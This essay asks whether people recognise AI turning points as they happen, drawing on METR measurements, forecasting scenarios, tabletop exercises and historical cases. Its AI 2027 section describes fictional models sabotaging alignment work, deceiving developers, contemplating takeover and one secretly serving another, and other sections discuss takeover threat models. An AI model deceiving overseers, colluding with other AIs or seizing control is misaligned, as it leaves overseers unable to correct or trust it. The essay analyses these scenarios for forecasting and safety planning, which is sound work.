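Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case from these figures against the forecasters. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Short horizons alone would not rule out fast progress, because they could still double quickly. Naam's better point is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. That is evidence about real research work, which METR's index mostly leaves out, though it comes from a different company.

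### Who has declared it

Altman wrote in the essay "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, that the takeoff had started. He described tools that help people build better AI as a larval form of self-improvement, and distinguished them from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. His claim looks good as a forecast but has little support as a description of June 2025, because METR's first trial was then measuring a slowdown, and METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to after October 2025, with AI becoming the main cause only later. Altman also gave no quantity that could have shown the claim to be wrong.

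By September 2026, OpenAI was more careful than its chief executive had been. It said that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that the overall pace probably would not keep up with the growth in code and experiments. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei urged developers that month to slow the improvement of their models. METR was then halfway through its review of Anthropic.

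The remaining disagreement is narrower than the declarations suggest. Hardly anyone disputes that AI has sped up coding at these companies. People disagree about whether it has sped up the discovery of better methods by tens of per cent or by a factor of two or more, and whether the gains extend to work that no computer can grade.

### What would settle it

An experiment inside a laboratory would come closest to measuring how much AI speeds up research. When a new internal model is ready, the laboratory could give it to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month later than the rest. It would then measure how much each team's discoveries reduced the computing needed to train a model to a given standard, rather than how much code the team wrote. The difference between the groups would show what the new model added. Repeating the experiment with each release would build up an estimate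 of the whole speed-up factor.

METR has proposed similar changes to its developer studies, such as randomising people instead of tasks, or running shorter experiments at higher pay. A laboratory has the advantage that it can require its employees to take part. But it has few teams, important discoveries are rare, and teams waiting for the model would hear ideas from teams already using it, which would make the model look less useful than it was. Comparing AI with no AI at all would also slow research. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, a team working without it would lose 1 − 1/1.7, or about 41%, of its progress during the experiment.

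Watching the trend takes fewer resources but more time. dprkay estimates Anthropic's recent pace at 29 index points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 15 points a year. The two trend lines therefore separate by a little over one point a month, while models with the same date on METR's graph can differ by more than a point and a half. It would take several months of scores to tell a lasting change in pace from a one-time jump, and outsiders would need the unreleased models' scores to do it on time. They would also need the staffing and computing records that Anthropic showed METR. Publishing those records a year late would let others check METR's conclusions while giving rivals little they could still use.

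## What the characters know in scenarios of advanced AI

Even after seeing Anthropic's records, METR's reviewers could give only a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. In a scenario, which is a story told with dates about how AI might develop, the narrator can state the figure, but the characters may not know it. The writer has to decide which characters know about each event, what evidence they have, and how soon they act on it.

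Well-known accounts of advanced AI differ widely on whether the people in them recognize a turning point as it happens. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a committee votes on whether to keep using a dangerous system. In Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, the US government recognizes the importance of AI in time to run its own project. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if one project pulled far ahead of the rest. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describe people losing control of the future without agreeing on any moment when it happened.

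*AI 2027* is the most detailed of these scenarios. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models (Agent-1 to Agent-5) take over more and more of its research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind. The narrator tracks this with a multiplier that measures only how much faster algorithms improve. The story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending at the committee's vote in October 2027.

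The dated rows below come from this story. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.

| Event | Who knows, and on what evidence | How sure they are | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027: Agent-2 brings the multiplier to 3 | About 200 staff, 50 US officials and several Chinese spies, from tests and briefings | Sure what it can do, unsure what it would want | OpenBrain keeps it secret |
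| February 2027: China steals Agent-2 | OpenBrain and the White House, from an alert about an unusual data transfer | Almost certain | Tighten security and attack DeepCent's computers, with little effect |
| March–August 2027: the multiplier rises from 4 to 25 | Staff see it daily; the President has seen an early Agent-3 by May | Officials agree that AGI is near, but not on what follows | Mostly add security until August, then plan for war and for a rogue AI |
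| July 2027: OpenBrain releases a weaker Agent-3 | The public, by using it | Sure that something big is happening, but not what | Investors rush in; most of the public disapproves |
| September 2027: Agent-4 is deceiving its developers | Safety researchers, from odd test results | Suspicious, without proof | Ask for a pause at once; the committee votes in October |
| Late 2027, race ending: Agent-5 secretly serves Agent-4 | No human; DeepCent's AI works it out in early 2028 | People grow more confident that it is safe | Give it more power |
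| Late 2027, slowdown ending: Agent-4's lies come out | Researchers, from contradictory answers | Sure enough to convince OpenBrain's leaders | Shut Agent-4 down |
| *Situational Awareness*: AGI arrives around 2027 | A few hundred people in 2024, US officials later | Officials become convinced | Start a government project by 2027 or 2028 |
| *Superintelligence*: one project gains a decisive lead | Perhaps the project itself; if the takeoff lasts only days, possibly nobody | The leader may be unsure | The leader may hold back |
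| *What failure looks like*, first story: people slowly lose control | Many people have a vague sense that something is wrong | No consensus | Push for reforms that miss the cause |
| *Gradual Disempowerment*: institutions stop needing people | Anyone can watch the separate trends | Unsure when they have gone too far | Nobody is in a position to decide for everyone |

### Who learns what in AI 2027

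OpenBrain's staff learn what their models can do much sooner than almost everyone else. Agent-1 brings the multiplier to 1.5 in early 2026, and the company later sells it. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 in-house. Agent-3, which arrives in March 2027, writes software better than any human and brings the multiplier to 4. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat this as roughly a doubling of overall AI progress, because algorithms account for only about half of that progress in the story and more computing accounts for the rest. METR's estimate for Anthropic reached about 2 in October 2026, five months ahead of the story.

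In AI 2027, the US government gets accurate information early. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials in February 2027, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but other cabinet members think this premature. In May the President's advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent, yet most people in politics, universities and the media still underestimate the pace. The White House grasps only in August that an intelligence explosion is under way, with AI improving AI faster and faster. The narrator explains that when AI was only doubling or tripling the speed of research, it was "easy to dismiss" as the equivalent of good personal assistants.

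Five months from Agent-3 to August would be a short recognition lag for most governments. But if the multiplier rises from 4 to 25 at a steady percentage rate over those months, then:

average multiplier = (25 − 4) / ln(25 / 4) ≈ 11.5

5 months × 11.5 ≈ 57 months

OpenBrain therefore gets through almost five years of ordinary algorithmic research while the government is making up its mind.

China's leaders are better informed than the American public, because their spies report on OpenBrain until August. The British government is still uninformed in May. It has an agreement to see models before OpenBrain deploys them, but the company counts only releases to outsiders as deployment. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence allies, including Britain, some useful information and limited access to Agent-3. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower gives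 an internal memo to the New York Times.

Some of OpenBrain's researchers misjudge their position too. By June most of the company's researchers can no longer contribute usefully, and those who haven't noticed get in the way by micromanaging their AI teams. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately included these mistakes, noting that most people, including most experts, seem to have underestimated AI progress over the previous decade.

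### The vote, and what the committee doesn't know

Nobody at OpenBrain can tell whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. In April 2027, after training Agent-3 to be honest, researchers catch it lying less often. They don't know whether it has become more honest or just better at lying.

The evidence against Agent-4 in September is stronger but still circumstantial. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it is thinking a lot about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks, but these tools are prone to false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until they understand what is going on. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent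 is only two months behind.

In October, after the leak, an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives takes over the decision on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The committee has the same evidence and knows about the danger in both endings, but weighs that danger differently. Two members changing sides would reverse the result.

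In AI 2027, the committee has to vote before it has proof that Agent-4 is misaligned, and it gets that proof only if it votes to slow down. In the slowdown ending, researchers isolate several older versions of Agent-4, ask each the same questions about its research, and get contradictory lies. In the race ending, OpenBrain retrains the model a little, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem.

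The race ending also contains a good example of misattribution. In November 2027 Agent-5 offers to help with everything from power plants to cyberattacks, and the committee is jubilant, believing that "now is the decisive moment to beat China". The month is close to decisive, but for whether humans or AIs will be in charge rather than for the contest with China. The characters are enjoying a season of "incredible optimism", while the narrator says December was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. This is one of Danto's narrative sentences, and no character could have known at the time that it was true.

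By 2028 people laugh at the safety researchers, whose predicted disasters have not happened. Earlier false alarms about AI-made bioweapons and disinformation have made everyone less willing to listen to the correct warning.

### A government that wakes up in time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to take more control than it does in *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner (2024), a summary of his essays, predicts that the government "will wake from its slumber" as the race intensifies, and that some form of government AGI project will follow by 2027 or 2028. In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain stays in charge of its own models until October 2027, then shares control with officials.

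In June 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming (quoted in Rose-Hulman's course slides, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1*, 2024). He expected the rest to catch up as governments did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when they did little until the threat was close and then acted within weeks. He thought the military stakes would be just as hard to ignore. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would leave armies without it hopelessly outclassed within years.

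Officials in this account may act late, but the danger becomes obvious while they still have time to organise. The pandemic is a weak precedent for that assumption, because governments could count hospital admissions and deaths, whereas a growing lead in AI research might be visible only inside the company that had it.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the essays' predictions against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on course. Most of the political prescriptions had not happened or had gone the other way. The laboratories had not merged, for example, and export controls had been loosened. The forecast of a government project runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong. Aschenbrenner also stood to profit if others were slow to see what was coming. He wrote that "virtually nobody" was pricing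 it in, and he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

### Whether the leader would know it was winning

Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a lead is large enough depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A project's members could therefore know everything about their own system and still not know whether they had such an advantage, because that also depends on what their rivals have and how they would respond.

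Bostrom wrote more about whether a leader would use its advantage than about whether it would recognise that advantage, but the two questions overlap. He compared the situation to that of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and may have been able to impose a world order, but did not. He listed confusion and uncertainty, along with moral limits and the cost of a takeover, among the things that could hold a human organisation back. He thought they would be less likely to restrain a superintelligent AI. Outsiders might have even less information. Bostrom warned that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours or days, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to respond.

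Others doubt that any project would get so far ahead. They expect steady growth spread over many projects, much as in the Industrial Revolution, with trade, theft and coalitions keeping the leader in check. Kokotajlo (2019) summarised this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before arguing against it. If the doubters are right, no leader will have a decisive advantage to recognise, though a leader might still wrongly believe it had one.

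In the scenario that Kokotajlo later helped write, the size of a lead is ambiguous enough that each side has reason to feel in danger. In August 2027 OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent. With algorithmic research running 25 times faster than normal, OpenBrain gets through 2 × 25 = 50 months of ordinary research in that time, or just over four years. Its leaders are considering a pause, which would use up calendar time, so a two-month lead looks thin to them. China's leaders worry that America could overpower them, so they have reason to see the same lead as four years of research, which is enormous.

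### Losing control without a decisive moment

In the first of two stories in *What failure looks like*, Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described AI getting very good at achieving whatever people can measure, until the pursuit of measurable goals gradually crowds out what people want. For example, a police force can use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. People get richer for a while. Much of the public feels that something has gone wrong, but its demands for reform are badly aimed, and well-informed people honestly disagree about whether things are going well. Christiano saw no particular point at which people would reach a consensus that the world had gone badly wrong.

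The second story does include a catastrophe that people would recognise immediately. AI systems that seek influence behave well while that serves them, until a shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, sets off a chain of failures across automated systems. By then people would be too dependent on these systems to recover, even if their recognition lag were zero.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without AIs deceiving anyone. It starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. Each replacement may be sensible for the company or ministry that makes it, and people may become better off in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks.

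Better information would help less here than in *AI 2027*. A business owner who understood the whole process would still lose customers to competitors who used more AI, and a country that held back alone would risk falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues want better measures of human influence, which might at least show where the trends are going. But the measurements would have to reach people who could act together, and the paper's central difficulty is that competition makes acting together hard.

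### What facilitators tell the players

In a tabletop exercise, people play the characters and choose what to do, so the exercise might show what decision-makers would fail to notice. Whether it does depends on how much the facilitator tells the players.

The best published record comes from Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed after 43 games. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. A turn represents two years and works like this:

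1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research capacity, without knowing what the others have chosen.
2. The facilitator works out all the results together, with dice for some of the uncertain ones.
3. The facilitator tells everyone what has happened in the world, including any harm caused by new AI products.
4. If a team acted in secret, the facilitator gives it the result privately.

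An authoritative narrator describes public events to the players, so they know more about those events than real officials would, but they can be completely wrong about what their rivals are doing.

Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and it often surprised players near the end, when they learned that all their work in the game might have been for nothing. Some government teams also misjudged which AI problems mattered. They kept working on misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons while companies were pursuing large-scale automation of jobs or the most advanced AI in the game. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy that AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew the risks well. In 39 of the 43 games, at least some players worked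 in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The finding about government teams is weaker than the one about theft, because governments were slow partly by design: the game was built so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Most of the evidence also comes from the memories of three facilitators who had helped design the game, and only 17 of the games have written records.

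Gruetzemacher and colleagues set the pace of AI progress in their game faster than they expected real progress to be, to shake players up, and the faster pace proved more accurate. They still had not specifically anticipated ChatGPT, and recalled being unprepared for their gut reaction to it.

The exercise based on *AI 2027* gives players a clearer start. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, it takes four hours and 8 to 14 people, and begins in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group starts there because this is the last point in its story that feels anything like a robust prediction. Players therefore don't have to discover that the coder exists or that it was stolen. Even so, in some of the 30 or more runs, governments were "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take power.

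Players can also agree on the facts and disagree about what they mean. In exercises run by the research organisation RAND on how the US government should respond to AGI, players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Those who thought that whoever got AGI first would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's normal procedures. An exercise that doesn't tell players what is happening should better test whether they can recognise a turning point. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, players get ambiguous intelligence about a laboratory that may have lost control of an AI, followed by signs of foreign interference and the possible discovery of AGI.

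### Why authors write characters who know

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* says that its goal was predictive accuracy. It describes claims about the future as "often frustratingly vague" and tries to be concrete, while acknowledging that this means depicting only one of many possible futures. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he thought it valuable to work through specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones.

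These aims explain why the scenarios are so detailed, but not why the characters know so much. Part of the reason is probably that readers can follow a choice. A writer can turn ten people arguing over a memo into a scene, and readers can ask themselves how they would have voted, but a million companies each buying slightly more software would be much harder to dramatise.

Alternative endings also require someone who could have chosen differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which they considered more plausible, and then wanted a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. They needed a point where the same facts could lead either way, and a closely divided committee provides one. The committee can divide only if its members have heard that Agent-4 may be dangerous. In a footnote, they call it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4 at all. Then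 there would be no memo, leak or vote, and the hopeful ending would have to start somewhere else.

Testing policies creates a similar need. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the same team announced a second scenario, this time about how the US government should act. The team tests a proposal by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better and seeing where problems arise. The story has to include officials who adopt the policy, and they need some reason to think it is time to do so.

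## What mistaken recognition implies for scenarios and plans

Participants in the earlier cases made mistakes about several different quantities, and in both directions.

| Who erred | About what quantity | Direction | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from February 2019 | Harm from GPT-2 | Probably too high | Nearly nine months |
| OpenAI staff, November 2022 | Use of ChatGPT | Far too low | Until the day after launch |
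| Nvidia's investors, from December 2024 | Cost of training a leading model | Ignored V3's figure, perhaps harmlessly | A month |
| Nvidia's investors, January 2025 | Demand for chips | Too low | Until about the summer |
| Altman, summer 2025 | Capability of GPT-5 | Too high | Until the launch, a few weeks later |
| Willison, November 2025 | What coding agents could do with little supervision | Too low | Six weeks |
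| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Speed-up of Anthropic's research | Too low, if METR is right | Under three months |

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos isn't in the table, because the company was roughly right about the coming wave of software flaws and it is too early to judge the rest.

These mistakes suggest an argument about more advanced AI. Here, a moment is decisive if people lose an important option once it passes, such as switching a system off.

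1. Participants often misjudge turning points as they happen.
2. Future decisive moments will resemble past turning points in the ways that made those hard to recognise.
3. Some scenarios and plans work only if the people in charge recognise the decisive moment.
4. Those scenarios therefore overstate how much people will choose deliberately, and those plans are fragile.

### How often people get it wrong

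People remember these cases partly because somebody got them wrong. OpenAI's betting pool became a famous story, but nobody retells how everyone correctly ignored a minor model. The cases prove that well-informed people make such mistakes, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because nobody has counted the releases that participants judged correctly.

The diplomatic cables of the 1970s are a fairer sample, since Risi, Sharma and colleagues didn't choose them for having been misjudged, and the diplomats' markings missed nine in ten of the cables that historians later chose. But cables are not AI models, so "often" in the first premise is still a guess. A weaker premise would be enough for the conclusion about plans, because a plan that ends in catastrophe whenever officials react late is a bad plan even if they are late only one time in five.

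Even if some specialist always notices a turning point early, decision-makers may not know in advance which one to listen to. Willison and Karpathy noticed V3 a month before investors panicked, but eleven months later Willison needed six weeks to conclude that Opus 4.5 was an inflection point. A minister who had learned from V3 to trust Willison would have been no quicker to notice the change in coding agents.

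### What laboratories can measure

Most of the mistakes in the table concern use, prices or harm, which depend on what millions of other people do. OpenAI's staff judged ChatGPT's capability quite well but misjudged demand for it. Laboratories test capability directly, so they might recognise a decisive gain even if they predict customers' behaviour poorly.

The decisive fact in the scenarios is usually something other than a test score. The characters in *AI 2027* need to know how much AI is speeding up research and whether a model shares its developers' goals, and no benchmark measures either one directly.

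Anthropic's attempt in February 2026 to rule out automated research shows how hard such judgments are. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a possible large speed-up before full automation, the stage that officials in *AI 2027* find easy to dismiss.

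Outsiders can't easily correct a laboratory's mistakes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it had not published, including its own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### Fission: four years of misreading, then a few weeks

Larger events may be easier to recognise. People noticed the atomic bomb without needing a benchmark, for example. But the discovery of nuclear fission, which made the bomb possible, gives this idea only mixed support.

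In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and found new radioactive substances. They thought they had made elements heavier than uranium, but they had split some of the uranium nuclei. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, but physicists mostly ignored the idea because they knew of no way for a single neutron to do that. Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize in physics partly for the supposed new elements.

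Some of the world's best physicists therefore produced fission for more than four years without recognising it. Like Darwin in the Welsh valley, they lacked the concept they needed. Noddack had it, but her colleagues had no particular reason to pick her suggestion out from the others.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium among the products of uranium bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom is little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom, so it could hardly have come from uranium that had merely gained a neutron. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split. Niels Bohr took the news to the United States in January 1939, and American laboratories repeated the experiment within days of a conference in Washington on the 26th. By the spring, physicists in Paris and New York had found that fission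 releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction would need.

Physicists recognized nuclear fission quickly in 1939 because the barium result was very hard to explain away and many laboratories already had the equipment to check it. Evidence that AI is speeding up research inside one company, by contrast, is open to several interpretations, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the company keeps most of it private.

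Physicists recognised within weeks that fission was a turning point in knowledge, but understanding it was not enough to show whether a bomb was practical. The US government did not commit itself to a full-scale effort to build one until almost three years after the Washington conference.

### Yudkowsky: there will be no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a gloomier lesson from the history of technology in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it.

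Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while checking whether anyone else looks worried, so they see only calm faces. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But an alarm gives people common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it is acceptable to leave and knows that everyone else knows it too. The argument that AGI will have no such alarm goes roughly like this:

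1. The timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know. To everybody else, the problem looks further from a solution than it is.
2. Even leading researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with today's tools. It will always feel hard, because nobody pays them to do easy things.
3. Every sign that AGI is close will therefore be open to dispute, as smoke is.
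4. No event short of AGI itself will create common knowledge that it is time to act.
5. People who plan to start work on safety when the sign comes will keep putting it off.

To support this, Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before the Wright brothers flew. He also cites Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before overseeing one. Both examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they are recollections, and a pioneer's success makes a better story if somebody doubted it shortly beforehand. Wright told the first story in a 1908 speech, and the second comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's memoirs.

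A conference panel provides better evidence, although Yudkowsky is the only source for it. Most of the famous AI researchers on the panel had agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, only two answered, tentatively. People with a working model of progress should have found two years easier to predict than several decades.

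Yudkowsky's third step has held up well. The essay imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, and in autumn 2026 informed people still could not agree whether research at one company had doubled in pace. Yudkowsky also expected people to remain about equally uncertain until very near the end. Forecasters changed their dates substantially during 2026, so that prediction fits less well unless the end is near.

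### Grace: alarms are things people build

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied four years later. She accepted that fear of looking foolish makes people less cautious, but doubted that they are waiting for an alarm, or that alarms work as Yudkowsky thinks (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all in its restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

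Grace thinks concern normally builds through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer and about the first genetic engineering experiments before any undeniable disaster, and their concern spread. On this view, someone who is unsure about AI today should keep reading the evidence, correct for embarrassment, and not conclude that the evidence will never get clearer.

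A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, replied that the rarity of alarms is the problem. Creating common knowledge takes resources, the commenter said, and people have not invested in a way to do it for AI. Grace had already partly answered this in the essay by noting that people build fire alarms and write the rules for responding to them. A university dean who orders students to leave whenever the bell rings doesn't look frightened, because the dean writes the rule when there is no fire.

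Grace seems to be right that groups usually become worried through escalating conversations, but these conversations take time. They protect people only if concern grows faster than the danger. Grace also suspected that, with AI, people would not agree to act until it was too late.

### Kapoor and Narayanan: there may be no moment to recognise

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute both the second and third premises. They argue that AGI is the opposite of a nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because an explosion is unmistakable and the bomb affected the war immediately. In their view, AGI would be neither unmistakable when it arrived nor immediate in its effects.

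One argument is that people care about AGI because of its expected effects, but developers have to define it by what a system can do. The effects also depend on what companies and governments do with the system afterwards, which may take decades. Nobody can know at release whether a system will transform the economy, so calling it AGI makes sense only in retrospect. Danto made a similar point that a rose can be called prize-winning only after it has won a prize.

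Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which some prominent commentators called AGI in spring 2025 while others saw a marginal improvement. They guess that these people had different kinds of work in mind, and that the gap between general ability and usefulness varies greatly from one job to another. They also blame the nuclear analogy for the surprise over DeepSeek, because people who thought of AI models as closely guarded weapons didn't expect the ability to build them to spread so quickly.

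They separate capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. If people control power, they can keep making decisions long after a system passes any particular test, and a company's announcement of AGI is "not an actionable event".

This argument is convincing about the label "AGI", but it doesn't rule out other decisive moments. The committee in *AI 2027* has to decide whether Agent-4 should keep running the company's research, regardless of whether it is AGI. That is a decision about power in exactly Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and people may be unable to reverse it. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they could be wrong about how quickly AI can improve itself, and they want early warning systems for rapid self-improvement. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, published 18 months later, makes this exception much more important.

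### Acting on a suspicion

The third premise has an obvious weakness. Leaders don't have to know a moment is decisive, only suspect it strongly enough to act. Szilard recalled that when Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent and called it remote, the physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Similarly, OpenAI could have arranged for more servers in November 2022 without expecting ChatGPT to be a hit.

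How strong a suspicion an alarm justifies depends on how rare decisive moments are. Suppose that one AI release in 50 is decisive, and that an alarm sounds for 80% of the decisive ones and 5% of the rest. In 1,000 releases:

decisive releases that set off the alarm = 20 × 0.80 = 16

other releases that set off the alarm = 980 × 0.05 = 49

share of alarms that are right = 16 / (16 + 49) ≈ 25%

Three-quarters of the alarms are false, and four decisive releases set off no alarm. Catching every decisive release would raise the share of correct alarms only to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%. People designing an alarm should therefore usually work on reducing false alarms first, as long as this doesn't make them miss more decisive releases.

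About a quarter of alarms are real (16 of every 65), so a leader who wants to be sure will ignore them. But responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the harm avoided in a real case is more than about four times the cost of one response, and a leader who weighs the two may decide to respond. Extra safeguards could easily meet that standard. Shutting down a company's best model in the middle of a race might meet it too, but the people paying for the shutdown would be much harder to convince.

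The calculation also assumes that people respond to the tenth alarm as they did to the first, but critics of Anthropic's warning about Mythos were still bringing up GPT-2 seven years later. Even a first alarm may not be enough to make people act. In the Intelligence Rising games, when facilitators offered teams a delay because of an imminent safety concern, none accepted. Suspicion is enough to justify acting in principle, but people under competitive pressure seem unlikely to act on it unless they have agreed beforehand what they will do.

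### What a delay costs

The same recognition lag does more harm when AI is improving faster. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time of time horizons, on its mostly software tasks, at about 3.6 months. If capability grows at a steady rate, then:

growth during the lag = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Six weeks is about 1.38 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, people who react six weeks late face systems about 2^(1.38/3.6) ≈ 1.3 times as capable. If capability doubled every month, the figure would be 2^1.38 ≈ 2.6. The lags in this table come from the earlier cases:

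| Lag | Growth if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| One day (the ChatGPT team) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| One month (investors and V3) | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| Six weeks (Willison and Opus 4.5) | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| Three months (roughly the AI Futures Project's lag) | 1.8 times | 8 times |

If AI capability doubled every month, officials would have to react within about 12 days for the systems they face to be only 1.3 times as capable as at the start. A government that takes six weeks to arrange briefings, check the evidence and hold a meeting would have to do all of it more than three times as fast.

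For time horizons, "1.3 times as capable" means that a model that could do 20-hour tasks half the time can now do 26-hour tasks half the time. It doesn't mean that the model is 1.3 times as useful or dangerous. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another, since a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. Six weeks of progress at the current rate might make no practical difference, or it might make a long task feasible, as a small gain may have done for coding agents in November 2025.

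### Deciding before the moment comes

If people can't rely on recognising the moment, they can set measurable thresholds in advance that trigger an action whether or not anyone judges the moment to be decisive. Grace recommended choosing benchmarks before anyone feels social pressure about them, and getting people with authority to agree on what should happen when a model meets them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drilled them as children, which suggests that officials and companies should rehearse their responses too.

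A plan that relies on a threshold also relies on being able to measure whether it has been crossed. Anthropic had a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its progress, but in August 2026 the company's central estimate was just below it, and those involved couldn't tell whether it had been crossed.

An earlier Anthropic rule handled uncertainty better. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections, unless it had established that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without knowing whether the model needed it.

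Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full report on the decision, reports that Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at some tasks related to such weapons. Some outside testers said that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though the evidence did not prove that it had. The company noted that when models approach a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status". A rule that waits for a definite answer will therefore be slowest to take effect when a model is near the threshold, which is when the answer matters most.

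Anthropic could act quickly because it had started work on the protections after its previous model, which did not need them. It used other language models to watch conversations and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make the model harder to steal. The protections used some extra computing and occasionally blocked legitimate questions, and Anthropic could remove them later if they proved unnecessary.

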